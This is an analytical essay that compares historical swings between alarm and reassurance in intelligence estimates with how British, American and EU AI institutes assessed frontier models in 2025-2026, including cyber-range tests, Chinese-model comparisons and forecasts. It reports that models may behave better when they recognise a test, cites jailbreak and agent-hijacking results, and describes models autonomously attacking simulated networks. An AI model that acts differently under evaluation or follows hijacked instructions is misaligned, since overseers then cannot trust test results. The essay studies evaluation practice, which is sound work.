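British estimates of German power in the 1930s, which the historian Wesley Wark describes in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), are perhaps the best-documented swing from reassurance to alarm before the Cold War. Until about 1936 they were too reassuring. The Air Ministry expected Germany to build its air force at a measured pace, because it thought a thorough nation would not sacrifice quality for speed. When Germany rearmed faster than expected, the estimates moved toward the worst case, and by the Munich crisis of September 1938 they greatly exaggerated what German bombers could do to Britain. Official planners had reckoned in 1937 that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. In 1939 the estimates became more balanced and more confident about a long war.

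Alarm about German bombers gave the British government another reason to avoid a fight in 1938, when Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain also thought that Hitler's aims were limited. His government was too alarmed about Germany's capabilities and not alarmed enough about its intentions, and both errors made concessions look more sensible.

American estimates of Soviet intentions swung more quickly. Two months after North Korea's surprise attack in June 1950, a CIA memorandum suggested that Soviet leaders might accept a substantial risk of war that year. In December the agencies warned that Moscow might already have decided on a general war. In January 1952 they finally judged, cautiously, that a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely that year. The surprise attack in Korea clearly contributed to the alarm but can't be the whole cause, because the CIA had dropped ORE's calmer judgment about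 the Soviets two weeks before it.

The strongest evidence that people were consciously correcting an earlier mistake comes from Iraq. Analysts had missed most of its large nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. American planners began the air war that January with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors also found that Iraq had been enriching uranium by an old electromagnetic method that Western intelligence had not expected it to use.

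In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld made a similar complaint about missile estimates. In Davis's account, the commission thought analysts relied too much on hard evidence of what a country had already achieved. It wanted them to consider alarming routes to a missile that they could not rule out, such as buying or stealing the technology. This is reasonable advice about a secretive state, but it makes an absence of evidence much less reassuring.

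American agencies judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had earlier underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and were determined not to repeat the mistake. Lord Butler's British inquiry of 2004 also found that overreaction to past errors had influenced assessments. The 2002 error also arose because analysts had much less information after inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and because Saddam Hussein's government often behaved as though it had something to hide.

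The attacks of September 2001 gave agencies another reason to fear missing a threat. Tetlock and Mellers think that blaming agencies for one error after another encourages symbolic changes instead of real reform, and they want both political parties to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy. In a separate chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, they warn that accountability is "no panacea". Experiments have found that different kinds of accountability affect judgment differently, so angry demands to hold someone responsible may not improve the next estimate.

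These cases show that swings happen, but not that every failure causes one. Writers are more likely to notice a reversal than two missed attacks in a row. Israeli intelligence misjudged Egypt in 1973, was too suspicious of Sadat's peace visit in 1977, and by 2023 was too reassuring about Hamas. The effect of a failure on later estimates may therefore fade, though nobody has measured how fast.

### Ukraine in 2022

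American agencies avoided the usual error about intentions before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. From the autumn of 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing a large attack, and the White House published much of what they had learned. But they greatly overrated the Russian army. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In March Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight.

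French intelligence made the opposite pair of judgments. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of staff, told *Le Monde* that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring such heavy losses that Russia would choose another option. They were right about the losses but assumed that Vladimir Putin expected them too, the mistake Nicoll had called transferred judgement. Their more accurate view of the Russian army therefore helped produce a worse forecast of the invasion.

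The American error about Russian capability probably had several causes. Analysts could count tanks and missiles more easily than they could judge training, supply or morale. Hedging toward the worst case may also have contributed. Here too hedging had a downside, since there seemed less point in sending heavy weapons to a Ukrainian army that might collapse in days.

Ukraine's government had reasons to keep people calm. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic, and he later said warning the public earlier would have cost the economy seven billion dollars a month. On a graded scale like Ikani's, the warning of a Russian invasion succeeded more in Washington than in Paris or Kyiv.

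### Does every cure make the other error worse?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts argued that the usual remedies for intelligence failure are either impractical or "mixed blessings" that create new problems while solving old ones. For alarm and reassurance, this means that reducing one error will tend to increase the other. Worst-case analysis is the clearest example, since it should reduce missed threats but, as Grabo warned, would make an agency lose its credibility.

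Betts notes that a Senate committee blamed the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly on officials who concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Largely the reverse had happened in the Middle East in October 1973, when people dismissed alarming reports because analysts had concluded in finished analysis that war was unlikely. A rule to trust the analysts would have helped in Cyprus but done harm in the Middle East. Giving every faction a fair hearing does not solve the problem either, because it strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones, and leaders who are not experts have trouble choosing between experts who disagree.

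Matthias made the point with a story about two brothers. One drove too fast and died when he hit a light pole. The other was so determined to avoid his brother's mistake that he went everywhere on foot, and a truck ran him over.

Betts's argument is strong against reforms that only change how readily an agency warns, but weaker against reforms that improve its information or skill. Better information or skill can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Satellite photographs reduced the overestimate of Soviet missiles without leading analysts to miss real ones. The nuclear forecasts that Miller studied shed most of their false alarms in the 1960s with almost no loss of hits. Such gains have limits, and *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, criticises inquiries for implying that a little more information or coordination would have produced the right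 answer.

The table lists the conditions under which agencies seem most likely to lean toward alarm or toward reassurance. "Evidence" means documented cases support the entry, though there are often only a few, and people often remember them because they went wrong. "Argument" means the mechanism is plausible but nobody has shown that it changes agencies' estimates. Several conditions can hold at once, and no study has measured which is strongest.

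| Condition | Expected lean | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts know little about an enemy's forces and regard overestimates as cheap | Alarm about capability | Evidence: Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s |
| A military service's budget depends on the threat | Alarm about that threat | Evidence, with exceptions such as Soviet ground forces |
| Leaders want support for action against a danger | Alarm in public statements | Evidence for leaders; argument for analysts |
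| Bad news attracts more attention than good | Alarm | Argument from psychological research |
| Weapons are easy to count, but training and morale are not | Alarm about capability | Evidence from one case: Russia in 2022 |
| The agency has recently missed a danger | Alarm | Evidence: Britain after 1936, Iraq in 2002 |
| A hostile state has hidden weapons before, and new information is scarce | Alarm | Evidence from one case: Iraq in 2002 |
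| A long peace comes before a sudden break | Reassurance | Evidence, mostly from reviews of failures |
| An attack would look foolish to the analysts | Reassurance about intentions | Evidence, mostly from reviews of failures |
| A recent warning seemed false | Reassurance | Evidence: Pearl Harbor, Israel in 1973 |
| Precautions are expensive or unpopular | Reassurance, or delay in acting | Evidence for leaders; argument for analysts |
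| Officials are committed to a policy that needs good news | Reassurance | Evidence from one well-documented case: Vietnam in 1963 |

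## Which of these pressures act on government AI institutes?

The conditions that pushed older agencies toward alarm or reassurance apply unevenly to AI institutes, partly because their governments want different things from them. The main institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union's AI Office.

### Three institutes and their governments

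Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" and told it to concentrate on crime and threats to national security, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). But he kept its other concerns, writing in a letter about the institute that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

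The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release, briefs British and allied officials, funds outside research and publishes many of its own studies. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

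Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models, so it depends on developers to hand them over. Early in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

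The American institute also originally had "Safety" in its name. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and acts as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, as MacKenzie notes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

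CAISI is small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

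The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which funds and directs it. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises the makers of general-purpose models, whose legal duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model. The Office is known more for its guidance and code of practice than for publishing test results.

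### How institutes differ from intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency studies people who are trying to hide what they are doing, while an AI institute can usually test a model directly, as often as its budget allows. But the institute needs the developer's consent, whereas Aman could tap Egypt's telephones without permission. Direct access and repeated tests help less in judging how a model tends to behave, because the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as Hamas apparently staged conversations for Israeli eavesdroppers.

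Outsiders can also check an institute's findings within months. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute exaggerated what a closed model could do, other researchers could test an open model of supposedly equal ability within about half a year and find it much weaker. This check is rough because the two models would differ in other ways, but nobody could check the CIA's estimate of the Soviet bomb in a similar way.

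Institutes usually report what a model can do and seldom predict when someone will use it to do harm. Other bodies come closer to predicting events. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This division of work protects the institutes from raising obvious false alarms, but leaves readers to work out how much danger a test result implies.

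Ministers also want an AI institute to support economic growth as well as security. In March 2025 the UK government presented the institute's new research grants as a way to raise public confidence in AI, and so increase its use and help the economy grow. By April 2026 two ministers were warning companies that AI models could increasingly find and exploit software weaknesses, work that had once required rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). An institute serving both aims has a reason to reassure people so that they adopt AI, but also to emphasise dangers that would justify more testing.

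### Which pressures are present?

The table applies the conditions found in the intelligence record to the institutes. Entries without specific evidence are arguments from how the institutes work.

| Condition | Usual lean | AI institutes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts know little about capabilities and treat overestimates as cheap | Alarm | Mostly absent, except when a developer withholds a model |
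| The budget depends on the threat | Alarm | Present in Britain; in the US, competition is a stronger argument for money than danger |
| Leaders want support for action against a danger | Alarm | Present in Britain; partly reversed in the US, where CAISI promotes the use of AI |
| Bad news attracts more attention | Alarm | Probably present |
| Weapons are easier to count than the ability to use them | Alarm | Present: testers can score hacking tasks more easily than they can judge criminals' plans |
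| The agency has recently missed a danger | Alarm | Uncertain: the 2026 breaches may have a similar effect |
| A rival has hidden weapons and information is scarce | Alarm | Absent for open Chinese models, possible for secret ones |
| A long calm comes before a sudden break | Reassurance | Reversed for capability, where people expect rapid change; present for rare disasters |
| An attack would look foolish to analysts | Reassurance | Possible: testers may expect a model to behave like a sensible employee |
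| A recent warning seemed false | Reassurance | Weak, because the institutes give few dated warnings |
| Precautions are expensive or unpopular | Reassurance | Present: delaying a release costs a developer money |
| Officials are committed to a policy that needs good news | Reassurance | Present in the US, and in Britain alongside security aims |

AI institutes' dependence on developers has no close equivalent in the intelligence cases. The AI Office's legal powers should make it less dependent, since companies have more to fear from the Office than it does from them.

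### Why institutes might exaggerate

The best evidence for this worry comes from the British institute. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham used their letter to call for an international agreement on AI. He also announced that the institute would publish proposed international standards, and he offered its expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*). If a warning brings an organisation new work and a larger role, its staff have an incentive to keep the threat looking serious, as Rosenberg described.

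But the institute did not need this letter to win its extra £120 million, which the Treasury had announced five weeks earlier. The directors also hedged. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quotes them as believing that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They were just as uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

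Burnham then added, apparently in his own words, that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed the phrase to the institute's letter. If the transcript correctly marks where the quotation ended, the newspaper was reporting a prime minister's comment as an official finding within hours. Cold War readers of intelligence estimates sometimes made them sound more certain in much the same way, so anyone accusing an institute of threat inflation should first check what its own staff wrote.

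In the United States the pressure comes more from rivalry with China. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, and listed American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI's staff can see which arguments attract money. Members of Congress also appealed to America's technological edge when they supported more funding in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

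It is less clear which error this rivalry would produce. A body seeking money to compete with China has a reason to make Chinese models look strong. But CAISI also wants other countries to buy American AI, which gives it a reason to make Chinese models look weak or insecure. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

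Developers may not object much when an institute exaggerates a model's capabilities. A finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking is alarming, but it also advertises the model's programming skill. Developers have more reason to resist findings that a model's safeguards fail or that it disobeys instructions.

### Why institutes might reassure

The strongest argument on this side is that developers can refuse to co-operate. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in September to let the British test a new model, its second refusal in a month. Even if no company threatens them, testers can see that a harsh report might lose them access to the next model. After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the government was asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

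Financial and personal ties also link the British institute to AI developers. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who launched the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had taken decisions in office in expectation of the job. None of this shows that anyone softened a test result, and the institute would know less if it didn't work closely with developers.

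Developers can also influence what the public learns after a test. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell which ones do.

The unpublished American framework creates a similar problem. If officials announce that a model has passed, outsiders will not know whether the model is safe or the test was easy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the same applies to test results. In October 1973 Israeli ministers were reassured by the silence of listening devices that were switched off, and people could likewise be reassured by the absence of bad results for a model that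 nobody had tested.

Institutes are probably somewhat more cautious because they fear issuing a warning that is later discredited. Burnham told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody. Parliamentary scrutiny could push an institute to explain its judgments more fully, but the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the British institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

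The November letter is evidence against a simple version of this argument, in which dependence on developers keeps an institute quiet. Seven weeks after the government announced that early access would continue, the institute's directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. However, the passages that Burnham and the press quoted were about the industry in general, and a company has less reason to punish that sort of criticism than to punish a damaging report on its own model.

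The AI Office has a different reason to wait. It can compel a company to co-operate, but it may have to defend any decision to restrict a model or fine its developer in court. Its lawyers will therefore want strong evidence, which could make a formal finding harder to reach even when its technical staff are worried.

### Predictions about capability

Institutes will probably describe present capabilities fairly well but predict that future ones will arrive later than they do. The British institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still (Woollacott 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

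A small error in the doubling time soon becomes a large error in the forecast. A forecaster who expects task length to double every eight months will predict an eightfold increase over two years, but if it doubles every five months, the increase will be about 28-fold. Forecasters who rely on a past average will be late whenever progress accelerates, though progress could also slow down.

Therefore, if the British institute publishes at least ten dated capability forecasts in 2027, there is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that at least two-thirds of them will prove too low or too late by the end of 2028. If more than half prove too high, critics will have good evidence that the institute errs toward alarm.

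CAISI's results are best compared with British tests of the same Chinese models. CAISI's interest in promoting American AI will probably, at odds of about two to one, lead it to report a longer Chinese lag than the British do. If both bodies publish estimates for at least five Chinese models released in 2027, CAISI should give the longer lag for most of them. Anyone checking this forecast would have to compare estimates for the same kind of task, because a model can be close behind in programming and much further behind in biology.

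### Predictions about misbehaviour

The pressures favour reassurance about misbehaviour, meaning a model acting against the instructions or wishes of the people responsible for it. This is because a bad finding embarrasses the developer, a model may behave better when tested, and ordinary users will try it in far more situations than testers can.

There is about a 75 per cent chance that the British and American institutes will have publicly warned of fewer than a third of the serious incidents of misbehaviour in 2027 and 2028 involving models they tested before release. Only incidents confirmed by a developer or public authority count, and a warning counts only if the institute that tested the model had publicly described that kind of behaviour in it before the incident. This measure would be unfair to an institute that warned a developer privately, so an auditor with access to confidential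 reports should repeat the count.

Comparing the AI Office with the British institute could test whether dependence on developers matters. If it does, then once the Office starts publishing detailed findings, it should criticise named models more seriously than the British institute criticises the same models. If the British reports are equally harsh, that would suggest that voluntary access is less of a constraint than it looks.

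### Predictions about real-world harm

Institutes will probably make different errors about common harms than about rare disasters. Burnham said that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. People looking harder for signs of AI may explain some of that increase, but forecasts based on earlier years would still have been too low. Most numerical forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks that institutes or their governments make in 2027 will probably also be too low.

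Most warnings of mass deaths, by contrast, should turn out to be false alarms. Institutes can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous biological task, but they know much less about who would use that help and whether they would succeed. If analysts predict an attack because a model could help with one, they will repeat the mistake that probably led American agencies to expect too many nuclear states. Of any warnings in 2027 that name a kind of AI-assisted attack capable of killing more than 1,000 people and give a period of two years or less, at least nine in ten should expire without such an attack. Some of those warnings could still be justified under the threshold rule.

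There may be few such warnings to score. Fewer than one in ten of the statements about future harm that the institutes publish in 2027 will probably give both a date and a numerical probability. Most will use words such as "could", as the directors did in their letter to Burnham.

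## How have AI institutes' assessments compared with what followed?

The AI institutes have a short record to compare with these predictions, but little of it is public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years. It shared the results mainly with the rest of the government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report came out on 18 December 2025, and officials promised in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that it would "cut through hype and misinformation". Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier private assessments were alarmist, complacent or about right.

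### How fast is AI getting better at hacking?

AISI wrote in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. It also reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. It gives models self-contained problems, such as breaking into a web application, and measures the length of each by how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on over a third of the problems and used estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

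According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the eight-month doubling time dates from November 2025, and an internal estimate in February 2026 cut it to 4.7 months. The shorter figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Progress was slower before then, so part of the revision may come from the choice of starting date. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

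By a rough calculation, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon would have grown to about 27 minutes six months later if it doubled every eight months, or about 39 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the model completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts between eight and twelve hours, on every attempt. One model is an unreliable starting point for a projection, and six tasks are too few to estimate Mythos Preview's horizon, but these problems are too small to explain the gap.

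AISI had said that its curve was "not a future prediction", but it described past results well. Leaving out any single earlier model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, an American non-profit. The close agreement could easily have made planners too confident, because it showed how well the curve fitted older models but not how the next two would perform.

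### The network that was supposed to last

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak path for models to find.

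AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. All three models in the table come from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

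That is a frank admission that AISI erred toward reassurance, even with better access to these models than almost any other outsider. It is weaker evidence than a dated forecast would be, because De Zoete gave no figure for "a lot longer" and disclosed the expectation only after it had failed. If Zero Energy had held for a year, the public might never have learned what AISI expected.

Testers are also bound to be surprised if they look only at whether a model finishes a cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successor succeeded every time. On The Last Ones, AISI gets earlier notice by counting how many steps a model completes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. Progress was therefore visible before any model could finish reliably.

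The security company Irregular also evaluated one of these models and reached a calmer conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI watched the same model break into a hardened network 11 times. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the evaluators used different targets. But a minister who read only one of them would have had a quite different idea of the danger depending on which it was.

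### Why a test can mislead in both directions

How much work testers let a model do greatly affects its score. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million of them. The limit lets it compare models over several years, but makes the newer ones look weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and it thinks models would do even better with more. It also runs the time-horizon tests with fairly simple supporting software, which lowers scores further.

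Even a careful assessment of a model can underrate a later version with the same name. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten. A difference that small could be luck, but the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

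Tests also become too easy. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often on AISI's tasks that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon for them. All these faults lead testers to understate what a model can do.

Other features of the same tests make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. In the older ranges, too, the attacker begins with a foothold inside the network.

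Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, since a thief or a determined user might get round them. AISI said in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results did not reflect performance with safeguards on. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 94 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51. Tests on undefended networks therefore measure the skills that have improved most but not evasion, which has hardly improved.

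AISI's results can therefore understate capability and overstate danger. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges, which should help reduce the overstatement.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI, the American institute, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, covered three models from DeepSeek. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best of the three. In tests of whether attackers could hijack software agents, those based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. When testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

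Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these findings much more dramatically. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics can quote him to argue either that CAISI belittles Chinese AI or that it exaggerates the danger. Lutnick's two claims are compatible, because a weaker model can also be less secure, but both suited the administration, which wanted to sell American AI abroad.

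In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI put a number on the lag. It borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. CAISI then converts ability into points, so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models that were about two months old.

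Both could be honest, because the lag depends heavily on which tests count. The table gives some of CAISI's scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| A 2024 mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |

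DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, which is reasonable but no more correct than other weightings. It committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also kept the software test private, which makes scores harder to inflate because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public questions. However, CAISI estimated the hacking score from only a sample of the challenges. It also acknowledged that its scores on one public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of its token budgets.

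The dispute returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reported that it ranked third on an independent index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DW described the model as a sign that the gap with American models was closing. CAISI and AISI tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, though better than any earlier open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it helping with attacks.

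On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then roughly five months old. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average may reassure people worried about competition with China, but the single success matters more to a company with a weak network, because anyone can download the model.

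CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap has held up fairly well so far. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, although that figure may not be independent of CAISI's. CAISI's finding on price did not last. In September 2025 it judged DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

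### Attacks and misbehaviour outside the laboratory

AI institutes have published almost no dated forecasts of harm, so the nearest record comes from the NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its forecasts use words that correspond to ranges of probability. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The second forecast seems to have been right, but the first is almost impossible to score because nobody has a reliable count of attacks that would not have happened without AI.

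In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would still be needed. On the government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The Zero Energy results make this forecast look too reassuring about capability, although the models there began with some access and faced no defenders. The NCSC also wrote that technical surprise was likely, which was sensible but gave readers no way to adjust the forecast.

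The forecast may still prove right about what criminals do. In November 2026 the NCSC found that the AI tools attackers were using exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, which fits the evasion scores in Irregular's tests.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no matching rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September. Experts had still seen no such rise on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber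 Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The rise had apparently begun while officials and reporters were still noting its absence. In early November the warning would have looked like a probable false alarm, but by the end of the month it looked roughly right about timing. It is less clear that the rise amounts to a fundamental transformation. The NCSC, which reported the outcome, belongs to the alliance that gave the warning, so it has a stake in whether the warning was right.

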